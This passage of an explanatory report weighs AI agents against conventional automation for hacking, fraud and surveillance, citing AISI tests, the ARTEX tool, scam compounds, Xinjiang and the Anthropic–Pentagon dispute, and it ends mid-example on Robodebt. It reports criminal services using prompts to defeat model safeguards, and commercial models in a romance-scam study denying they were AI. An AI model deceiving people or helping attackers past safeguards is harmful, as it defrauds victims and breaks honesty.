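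The price of an attempt at The Last Ones varies widely with the model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's figures for a run of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, so it has no cost per success, and GLM-5.2 performed only about as well as the older Opus 4.5.

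Criminals may soon have better models. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, and AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months on its cyber tests in 2025. The NCSC expects open models to have abilities like Astra's during 2027. AISI's testers disabled Astra's safeguards, which nobody outside could do, but people who download an open model can change it as they like.

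Slammer remains much cheaper per victim because its author wrote it once and the infected machines then spread it using their owners' electricity. It also infected tens of thousands of machines in a small fraction of the time that GPT-6.2 Astra needed for one network. For $168, however, the agent can attack a network whose weaknesses nobody has yet worked out.

### What criminals actually use

Criminals can buy stolen passwords in bulk, or rent ransomware (malware that locks up files until the victim pays) from developers who take a share of the proceeds, so most don't need to break into a network like Zero Energy. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found that intruders got in by misusing passwords or other credentials in 22% of cases and through software flaws in 20%. The figures don't show how often intruders used AI, but both methods are much older than AI agents.

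Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, looked for signs of criminals using AI in CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums. According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, most of these criminals lack the skills or resources to do anything very new with AI. AI worked best for hiding patterns that defenders look for, and for running social media bots that harass women and earn money from fraud.

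Forum posts are an imperfect sample, because skilled groups and government hackers have good reasons not to discuss their methods there. But other studies from the period found much the same. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a study in which many criminal AI services only resold access to mainstream models, with a prompt meant to defeat the safeguards. Customers complained about quality, and the services often disappeared quickly. The security company Rapid7 concluded in June that criminals were using AI to speed up routine work such as drafting phishing messages, not for the fully autonomous hacking that people had expected (*Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026)).

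In January 2025, Google's threat analysts reported that government hackers had used the company's model, Gemini, to research targets, translate text and fix code, but had not gained any new abilities from it. That November, the analysts described the first malware that queried a language model while running. One experimental program used Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google thought this one could not yet break into anything, but Russian hackers had used another such program against Ukraine. These programs were the first small departures from malware whose author has to decide everything beforehand.

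### ARTEX

In August 2026 a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX, a free program for testing a network's defences. It connects to almost any language model and turns a plain-language instruction into tasks for AI agents. Criminals and government hackers quickly adopted it. The developer removed the program in October, but copies stayed in circulation. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had in some cases gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*).

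The FBI said the AI hacking tool ARTEX lets people with very little technical skill run complicated attacks on many targets at once. One campaign against South Korean banks exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* adds that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

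Intruders who had compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that these were attempts, not confirmed breaches. The security firm Huntress found that at least 162 succeeded, or about 7%. Researchers found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but some may belong to professional security testers. In a Chinese espionage campaign against more than 200 organisations, CrowdStrike counted at least nine compromises. A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little effort, though ARTEX makes so many attempts that it tends to set off alarms.

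Attackers also keep their costs down. According to the FBI, most use ARTEX with DeepSeek models, which are cheap and rarely refuse requests that look like security tests. Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents searching for other people's credentials for AI services. The attackers then ran further searches on the stolen accounts, at the victims' expense. Amazon had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was responsible, and it could not confirm the agents' reports of activity elsewhere.

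Three hours is fast but within reach of human intruders. CrowdStrike found that in 2024 criminals took an average of 48 minutes to get from their first foothold in a network to a second machine. That covers a shorter part of the attack than the FBI's three hours, so the two times can't be compared directly. Still, it suggests that ARTEX helps attackers mainly by letting more people attack, and letting them attack more targets at once. Its marginal risk depends on how many of its victims would have escaped if the attackers had been limited to older tools, which nobody has estimated.

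ARTEX contradicts the forum studies less than it seems to. Most cybercriminals have always depended on tools built by more skilled people, and ARTEX is another such tool, with agents inside it. The average criminal can't invent a new use for AI, but he may still download one. The studies also mostly cover a time before such a tool was freely available. In early December the FBI began a 90-day campaign in all 55 of its field offices to help companies deal with faster, AI-driven attacks (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*).

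In nearly all these cases a person still chose to attack. The main exception is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

### Which came first and which is cheaper

Conventional malware disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, when the Morris worm spread, 37 years before Anthropic reported on GTG-1002, a hacking campaign that used AI agents. No publicly known attack by AI agents has caused losses close to those from the 2017 NotPetya malware, though criminals have used agents widely for only a few months.

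Which tool is cheaper depends on the target. A worm costs almost nothing per victim when many machines share an unpatched flaw, and a stolen password is cheap when it still works. Existing kits are enough for the many crimes that need nothing more. An agent can already find a way into an unfamiliar network more cheaply than a skilled person can, at least in tests where nobody is defending the network, and ARTEX has begun to make agents available to people who could never have hired such a person.

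Some future attacks could combine the two rather than substitute one for the other. An agent could find an unknown flaw for a few hundred dollars, and a person could then write a conventional worm that exploits it and spreads for free. Defenders can use the same agents to find and fix the flaw first, and some have reported large advances in doing so, according to AISI. But the owners of vulnerable machines still have to install the patch, and in Slammer's case tens of thousands hadn't done so after six months.

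## Automated fraud and what it costs

Fraud that uses a robocaller to transfer anyone who presses 1 has two stages. First, a program contacts a huge number of people at almost no cost. The second stage is talking to the few who respond, sometimes for months, which until recently usually required a person.

YouMail, a company that sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received nearly 53 billion robocalls in 2024, or about 150 each. Many were legal, such as appointment reminders. But no gang could pay people to dial numbers on anything like that scale, so conventional automation has long been the cheapest way to reach potential victims. It is less clear which tool is cheapest for a whole fraud, from the first message to taking the victim's money.

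### Spam that sells pills

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how many spam emails it takes to make one sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of computers that criminals had infected and were using to send spam. The infected machines got their instructions through relays, and the researchers ran eight of these relays. They changed the email links in the instructions passing through, so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the spammers' websites.

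One spam campaign sent about 348 million emails advertising an online pharmacy in 19 days, according to the slides for *Spamalytics*. About 10,500 people visited the site, and 28 of them went on to the purchase page. The researchers' copy of the site couldn't take payments, so they counted each of those 28 as a sale, which works out to about one sale for every 12.5 million emails.

Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails, so at that price the emails needed for each sale would have cost about $1,000 to send. Pharmacies paid spammers a commission of 40 to 50%. A spammer who paid the going rate for sending emails would have needed orders of at least $2,000 to break even, but the orders averaged close to $100. Storm's owners could presumably make money only because they sent the emails from other people's computers.

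Advertising by post cost far more per message than spam but less per response. At the low end of the estimates Kanich and colleagues cite, a legitimate company paid $250 to send a thousand letters, and about 2% of recipients responded, so each response cost about $12. A response isn't always a sale, but the gap is so large that the letters probably cost less per sale too. Spam cost so little to send that its senders could tolerate a very low success rate.

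People were much more willing to click on something free. Two other Storm campaigns sent about 122 million emails inviting people to open an electronic postcard or an April Fool's joke. The link led to a program, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless one, and 541 computers ran it. This was roughly one for every 226,000 emails, more than fifty times the rate for pills.

In all three campaigns, written rules handled everything from the first email to the order form or the infection. An AI agent would have had little to do except write better emails. But few people will send their savings to a stranger because of one email, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a yearly count of complaints about internet crime, suggests that larger sums usually take persuasion. Among people under 60 who gave their age, the average loss was about $1,000 per phishing complaint and about $82,000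 per investment fraud complaint. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the FBI files each complaint under one type of crime, and a phishing email may be the first step in a fraud that it files under another.

### The cost of talking to the wrong people

Most people who answer a fraudster never pay him. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made this the basis of a simple model. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, compared these people to the false alarms of a virus scanner, since each one uses up effort for nothing. In slightly simplified notation, a fraudster's profit is

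profit = N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C)

A fraudster can target N people, and a fraction d of them are viable, meaning they would pay if he pursued them. He pursues a fraction t of the viable people and a fraction f of everyone else. Each viable person he pursues brings a net gain of G, and each non-viable person he pursues costs him C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that he pursues half of the viable people (t = 0.5) and 5% of the rest (f = 0.05), and that each success brings in $2,000. If each failure costs $20 in wages, he breaks even when

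d × 0.5 × $2,000 = (1 − d) × 0.05 × $20

which makes d about 1 in 1,000. If an AI agent holds the conversations and each failure costs 20 cents, he breaks even at about 1 in 100,000. For a million targets, his profits would be:

| Viable people | Each failure costs $20 | Each failure costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | $1,002,000 | $1,990,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | Loss of $800,000 | $190,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | Loss of $980,000 | $10,000 |

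AI roughly doubles the fraudster's profit when victims are common. When they are rarer, fraud that would not be worth attempting without AI becomes profitable.

The formula leaves out the cost of first contact, but emailing all one million people would cost only $80 at Storm's prices. The wasted conversations cost about $1 million with human labour and $10,000 with AI. Making contact free would therefore hardly change the fraudster's decision in either case, whereas cheaper conversation changes it a great deal. AI matters most in types of fraud that were limited by human labour.

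Twenty cents is a plausible price for a long text conversation. At the price the AI Security Institute paid for DeepSeek V4-Pro in its hacking tests, 20 cents buys about 17 million tokens. If the model processed 10,000 tokens of earlier conversation before each reply, that would cover about 1,700 replies. A fraudster would also need accounts, phone numbers and somebody to keep the system running, and a synthetic voice would cost more than text.

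The invented example probably understates the effect, because it keeps t and f fixed. A fraudster whose failures cost less can afford to pursue less promising people. Herley showed that the best place to stop depends on

(1 − d)/d × C/G

so if C falls by a factor of 100, this quantity does too. In one of his illustrations, the fraudster can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time. When the quantity is 100, he should pursue only 5% of the viable people. When it is 1, he should pursue 82% of them, along with about 600 times as many people who will never pay. Cheaper conversation would therefore also mean that many more people have to deal with fraudsters, even if they lose nothing.

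The model may also explain why some fraudsters tell such ridiculous stories. An email about a Nigerian fortune puts off almost everyone who would become suspicious later, so the fraudster wastes less time. Suppose that, in the invented example, the story halves t to 0.25 but cuts f to 0.005. With human labour at $20 per failure, the fraud then pays when victims are more common than about 1 in 5,000, instead of 1 in 1,000. A fixed email is conventional automation that replaces some labour, though it helps the fraudster much less than cutting the cost of conversation to 20 cents.

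Herley didn't have data on which emails succeed. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests that beginners may send the Nigerian stories because they are familiar and take little effort, while more skilled fraudsters make more money with others. That may well be right, and it would undermine Herley's answer to the question in his title. It would weaken his model less, because beginners also have to spend time on people who don't pay.

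### AI against human experts

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI can carry out spear phishing as well as people. The researchers sent phishing emails to 101 participants in four groups. The control group received arbitrary phishing emails. The second group received emails from human experts, and the third received emails from an AI tool that gathered information about each person, built a profile and wrote the message. The fourth group received emails from the AI tool working with human help.

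| Who wrote the emails | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 25 people, so the AI's true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The experiment was too small to show that AI matched the experts, but both clearly did better than the arbitrary emails. It also doesn't show how much of the advantage required AI or an expert, because no group received emails made by a program that filled in a template with each person's name and employer. And people who click on a link don't necessarily go on to lose money.

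Later tests have been larger but not always easier to interpret. Hoxhunt reported that its AI's phishing emails were 31% less effective than those of its human experts in 2023 but 24% more effective by March 2025. The company sells training in recognising phishing, so it benefits if people find the result alarming. Later that year, Reuters and Heiding sent emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked, close to the rate for the arbitrary emails in the first experiment. Click rates depend so much on the audience and the message that comparing them between studies makes little sense.

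After the first email in a romance scam, the fraudster spends weeks or months becoming the victim's friend or partner, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether AI could do the part that builds trust. They told 22 participants that they would be chatting with two people for a week, but one of the two was an AI agent set up to text like a human.

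The participants trusted the AI more than the human, and about ten of the 22 (46%) did what it asked, compared with about four (18%) for the human. The difference in trust was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the study was too small to show how large AI's advantage is. A week is also much shorter than many real scams, and doing what a chat partner asks in a study is different from handing over your savings.

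The researchers also tested whether safeguards would stop such a scam. The commercial models they tried denied being AI even when asked directly. Three popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-scam conversations, probably because each message looks like ordinary friendliness. So AI companies can't easily stop fraudsters from using their models this way, even if fraudsters have no good substitute and stopping them would prevent a lot of harm.

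### The scam compounds

Romance scams have mostly relied on people, many of them prisoners. UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026) reports credible estimates that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia. Recruiters lured many with offers of ordinary jobs. Managers then took their passports and punished them for missing targets, sometimes by beating them or immersing them in water for hours. The trafficking victims came from at least 66 countries.

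Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or for the compounds, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and built their trust. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, managed the business or ran its technology. One division may not be typical, but most of its labour went into conversation, roughly as Herley's model would predict.

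The compounds already used a good deal of conventional automation. A trafficking victim said that anyone could buy a copy of a fake investment site online for a little over $200. Specialists automated the first contact with targets, and workers copied and pasted lines from scripts. If scripts had been enough, a program could have pasted them, and the syndicates would not have needed to kidnap and guard people to do it. The syndicates still kept many people at keyboards, which is fairly good evidence that written rules couldn't replace them.

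It could also mean that forced labour was too cheap to be worth replacing. But a compound has to feed and house its workers, pay guards and bribe officials. A raid can also shut it down, as happened in February 2025, when about 7,000 people got out of compounds on the border between Thailand and Myanmar. An AI system doesn't need the buildings and is easier to move.

The syndicates may still be slow to switch to AI, because their current operations are very profitable. The UN cites an estimate that they earn $43.8 billion a year in the Mekong region, where most of the compounds are. Divided among all 300,000 workers in Southeast Asia, that comes to about $146,000 each. Both numbers are rough, but an operation that earns anything like that much per worker can profit from adding people even if AI would be cheaper. So far, the syndicates have mainly used AI to help their existing workers, for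 example by creating deepfakes and by translating messages, which lets workers defraud people whose language they can't speak.

If AI replaces the workers in scam compounds, fewer people may be trafficked into them, but more people may lose money to fraud. A count of financial losses would not show the drop in trafficking.

Fraud in the region seems to have grown quickly. Fortune (2026) reports a UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimate that scams cost victims in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. According to RTHK (2026), losses had at least tripled since 2023. But UNODC (2024) estimated 2023 losses at $18 billion to $37 billion for East and Southeast Asia alone. Even ignoring this difference in coverage, the low estimate for 2025 is only about 2.4 times the high estimate for 2023.

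None of these totals shows how much of the growth came from AI. Criminals have also become better organised. Koroleva's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (2026) describes syndicates that share financial and operational infrastructure across several kinds of crime. UNICRI, a UN crime research institute, reports in *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026) that these syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools to other criminals, much as ransomware developers rent out malware.

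### How much reported fraud involves AI

People reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this. The FBI, which has started to count AI-related complaints separately, recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of about $893 million. That is around 2% of all complaints and 4% of the losses.

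These percentages are poor measures of how much fraud uses AI, because the FBI classifies a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. The count might include somebody who lost money to a fake company that promised profits from "AI trading", even if the fraudsters used no AI, but it would leave out somebody who spent two months chatting with an AI agent without suspecting it was AI.

The second problem is probably larger, since victims don't notice a good deepfake or chatbot. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money, is a likely example. Chatbots are well suited to writing these emails, but only about $30 million of the losses came from complaints that mentioned AI, less than 2% of the losses reported by people under 60 alone. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is likely but not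 certain, because nobody knows how many of the complaints only mention AI in passing.

Investment fraud makes up $632 million of the AI-related losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes that amount as confirmed to be AI-assisted, which is too strong, because the FBI says only that complainants reported a connection with AI. The same article puts all investment fraud losses at $8.6 billion. By these figures, the average loss per complaint was about $145,000 for AI-related investment fraud, compared with $118,000 for investment fraud as a whole. The difference may arise partly because AI makes fraudsters more persuasive, but people who lose more may also investigate more carefully and so be more likely to mention AI.

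The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to all online scams and crimes in 2025 and $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's numbers to account for victims who never file a complaint, so its estimate isn't independent evidence about AI's share. If victims who don't notice the AI are also less likely to report the fraud, multiplying everything by seven would still undercount them.

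Even an accurate count of frauds that use AI would not measure how much risk AI adds, since many of the same victims would have lost money to a human fraudster. A rough check is to compare how fast losses grew before and after good chatbots became available. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, about 57% a year. ChatGPT was released in the last weeks of 2022, and from then until 2025 losses grew by about 27% a year.

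The slower growth makes it hard to argue that AI caused most of the increase. It doesn't show that AI had no effect, though, because the pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom probably inflated the earlier growth, and losses might have levelled off without AI.

### Which tool suits which stage

Fraudsters used this kind of story long before computers. In the "Spanish Prisoner" swindle, common by the nineteenth century, a letter asked for money to help free a wealthy captive and promised a share of his fortune. Spam and robocalls automated the sending decades before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. The claim that ordinary automation comes first is therefore true for fraud as a whole, but when AI takes over a long conversation, it mostly replaces a person rather than an older program.

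There are exceptions where the conversation is short. Since about 2021, criminals have rented bots that phone a bank's customers, play a recorded warning about fraud and ask them to type in the code the bank has just texted them. Written rules are enough for these calls because the fraudster knows what he needs and the victim has only a few ways to respond.

Conventional tools are probably still the cheapest way to commit frauds that end with a click, an order form or a code. AI can write better messages, but it can't make sending them much cheaper. Conventional tools don't seem to work well enough for their low price to matter in frauds that depend on weeks of persuasion. AI is almost certainly cheaper than paid labour for these conversations and probably cheaper than forced labour, though the best direct evidence that it can win people's trust comes from 22 participants. The claim about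 cost may therefore hold for most fraud attempts but not for much of the money lost, because investment fraud alone accounts for about two fifths of reported losses.

Fraudsters who automate their conversations with victims still have to move the money. Herley pointed out that thieves can steal bank passwords by the million but have to recruit people to help empty the accounts. Cryptocurrency, which runs on conventional software, has made moving money easier. It was involved in more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 and about 74% of the AI-related losses, so even when AI persuaded the victims, the money often moved through conventional software.

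## Surveillance and automated decisions about people

Surveillance involves collecting information about people, searching it for the parts that might matter, and working out what those parts mean. Before computers, all three steps took human labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, one for roughly every 180 citizens, and about twice as many informants.

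Conventional automation made it easy to collect and search records of people's communications, but interpreting them still took people. A telephone exchange records who called whom without anyone listening, and a database finds every call to one number in a moment. Neither can determine whether the callers were planning a crime. On 10 September 2001 the NSA, the American agency that intercepts communications, recorded two messages in Arabic, "Tomorrow is zero hour" and "The match is about to begin". Its translators didn't reach them until 12 September. The messages named no place or target, so reading them sooner might not have helped anyone.

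### The price of following a car

In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled that police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and tracked its movements for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito joked that doing this in the eighteenth century would have required a very tiny constable hiding in a coach. He also wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because following someone for a month cost so much. He gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*.

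An FBI agent costs about $131,000 a year for 2,600 hours of work, or $50 an hour. One agent on foot tends to lose the suspect or get noticed, so following somebody secretly takes about five. Two agents spend an hour installing a GPS tracker and another hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service charges $40 a month. Phone companies already know roughly where each phone is and sell that information to the police, at prices that varied widely in 2009.

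| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

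Following someone with five cars costs 770 times as much as using the tracker. The beeper saves much less, because two agents still have to follow it by car. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance ten times cheaper, though they admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary.

Their figures leave out the price of the equipment and the cost of reviewing the data. A tracker that logs the car's position once a minute produces 40,320 positions in 28 days. A written rule can list every address where the car stopped for ten minutes, but an agent has to decide which stops matter. Suppose that takes eight hours, or $400. For one suspect, the tracker is still far cheaper than five cars. For a million people, Sprint's data would cost $30 million at its 2009 price and the agents' time would cost $400 million,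 so reviewing the data would be the main expense.

### The police app in Xinjiang

In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of an app that police in Xinjiang, in northwest China, used to communicate with the region's central surveillance system. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, describes the findings.

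The app required officials to record people's height to the centimetre, blood type, car colour, bank accounts, relatives, religious and political status, and whether they used any of 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. The central system also tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles, and received data on electricity use and visits to petrol stations. It linked all this data to each person's identity number.

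Much of the system appeared to run on simple rules of the form "if a, then b". It sent an official to investigate if, for example:

- the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner
- a household used an unusual amount of electricity
- a phone, identity card or vehicle dropped out of the system's view
- somebody had stayed abroad too long
- somebody's relative had a new phone number.

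The official then chose an explanation from a menu. For the electricity, the choices included building work, new appliances, being a farmer, and having no explanation, which counted as suspicious. He also had to decide whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, officers could receive instructions from the app to collect more information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

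A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall after his release from detention, and the police advised him to stay at home. Officers found WhatsApp on another man's phone. His wife sent a receipt showing that he had bought the phone abroad, but officers took him to a political education camp soon afterwards. The camps held up to one million people, according to credible estimates.

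The system could flag suspects using only rules, but the government needed many people to deal with them. From 2014 it sent 200,000 officials to visit households and gather information. One official described colleagues whose eyes were red and tired from trying to keep up with the work the system generated, and Human Rights Watch was unsure how long the authorities could sustain this workload.

The investigators could not log in to the app or examine the central system, which might have used learned algorithms that left no trace in the app. Some of the cameras that sent data to the central system had face recognition. So the app is good evidence that written rules can select people for detention, but it does not show that the whole system worked without AI.

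Later reports suggested that the harm was greater than the app alone had indicated, but that the technology was not much more sophisticated. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese documents showing that the system had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and that officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps. In 2020 Human Rights Watch studied a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture and found that only about a tenth were detained for alleged terrorism or extremism. In 2023 it described how police in the regional capital had searched 1.2 million phones for some 50,000 banned files. Their software used conventional automation, calculating a short code from each file's contents and looking for the same code on a list.

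### Faces and number plates

Video used to be easy to collect but slow to search, because somebody had to watch it. Face recognition automates the search. A learned network turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. A written rule then compares the list with those on file and raises an alert if two are close enough. If the police require a closer match, they get fewer false alerts but miss more of the people they want.

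London's Metropolitan Police used facial recognition to scan more than three million passing faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result. It counted only ten false alerts, but eight of them involved Black people. Neither people nor written rules were a practical substitute for the software, since no officer could remember a watchlist of thousands of faces and pick them out of a crowd.

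Number-plate readers are a less clear case, since British police were testing them around 1980 with much simpler techniques. Flock Safety, an American company, now sells them as part of an AI system. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* reports that Flock scans twenty billion vehicles a month and sends automatic alerts to armed officers within seconds. The United States has fewer than 300 million vehicles, so that figure must include repeat scans, averaging about 70 per vehicle. Cities have typically paid around $3,000 a year for a camera, or 34 cents an hour. That is about the hourly cost of Bankston and Soltani's tracker over 28 days, but the camera records every passing car instead of following just one.

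Mistakes by these systems can be dangerous because police act on them. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026), describes how officers in Arkansas held a young couple and their baby at gunpoint after a license plate reader wrongly flagged their car as stolen. Better AI would help prevent false alerts caused by a camera misreading a character, but not those caused by an outdated list of stolen cars.

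### Reading everyone's messages

Language models can take over some of the third step, because they can summarise a conversation, translate it, and answer questions about it. The saving is potentially enormous. Suppose a person sends and receives 1,500 words of messages a day. At 250 words a minute, an agent on $50 an hour would need six minutes a day to read them:

human reader: 6 minutes × 365 = 36.5 hours, or about $1,825 a year

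Those words come to about 2,000 tokens a day, or 730,000 a year. The AI Security Institute paid $1.19 per 100 million tokens for DeepSeek V4-Pro in its hacking tests:

language model: 730,000 / 100,000,000 × $1.19 ≈ $0.009 a year

For a million people, the agents would cost $1.8 billion and the model less than $9,000. The model's real price would probably be higher, because AI companies often charge less for text that a model has already processed, and hacking agents reread a lot of text. But even at fifty times the price, the model would cost 43 cents per person. That would still be a more than 4,000-fold drop in cost, far beyond the tenfold drop that warrants new legal limits under Bankston and Soltani's rule.

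A model that reads people's messages can misunderstand them. Suppose it reads the messages of a million people, ten of whom are planning an attack. If it flags all ten but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, the police have about 1,010 suspects, 99% of whom are innocent. Police who have to prove their cases could use this list only as a starting point, though reading 1,010 people's messages is much easier than reading a million people's. A government that is willing to detain people for using WhatsApp has less reason to care about the errors.

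Evidence of real use is patchy, as expected for secret work. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently run from China, that used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The following month the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations so that officers could ask it questions about particular people. Neither report reliably measured how much human work the models replaced.

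### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A public dispute in 2026 gives a better idea of what a government might want from language models. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

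Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, explained the second exception in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called its use for mass surveillance at home "incompatible with democratic values". He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that each record may be harmless by itself, but that powerful AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

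Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)" (NOTUS, *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*). He also said it would not let any company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

Anthropic and the Pentagon could both be telling the truth, because they disagreed about what counts as surveillance. If buying and analysing commercial data is legal, a promise to obey the law doesn't rule it out. The Spokesman-Review, citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence law, but not to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans. The Decoder reports that these data included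 locations and browsing histories. OpenAI then signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) notes that the contract restricts the "unconstrained" collection of private information but doesn't cover public information, which critics say can also be used for mass surveillance.

After the talks failed, the government labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and told federal agencies to stop using its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind these actions "slim", and the judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one. Reuters'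 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the law concerned what the company did, not why. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree to do so.

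Conventional programs can profile millions of people well when the records are tidy and share an identifier. Advertisers and data brokers have built such profiles for years, and the Xinjiang system joined petrol, phone and electricity records by identity number. The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes David Bader, a computer scientist, who said that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be computationally impractical. Given these earlier systems, his claim seems too strong, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon doesn't show that the Pentagon needed AI to build such profiles. AI adds more for matching records that don't share an identifier, or for interpreting what people wrote, such as the chatbot and search queries that the Atlantic said were among the data at issue.

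The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed with the August ruling. But in a comment reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, it argued that Americans' privacy shouldn't depend on contract talks between the military and an AI company, and that Congress should pass a law. Anthropic's refusal protects people only briefly if the Pentagon can use another company's model for the same work.

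### Robodebt

Automated decisions can ruin people's lives even when nobody set out to harm them. From 2016, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government used a program to find people who had been overpaid welfare. The program divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

The rule works for people with steady incomes. But consider an invented claimant who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She reported everything honestly and owes nothing. The program, however, would calculate:

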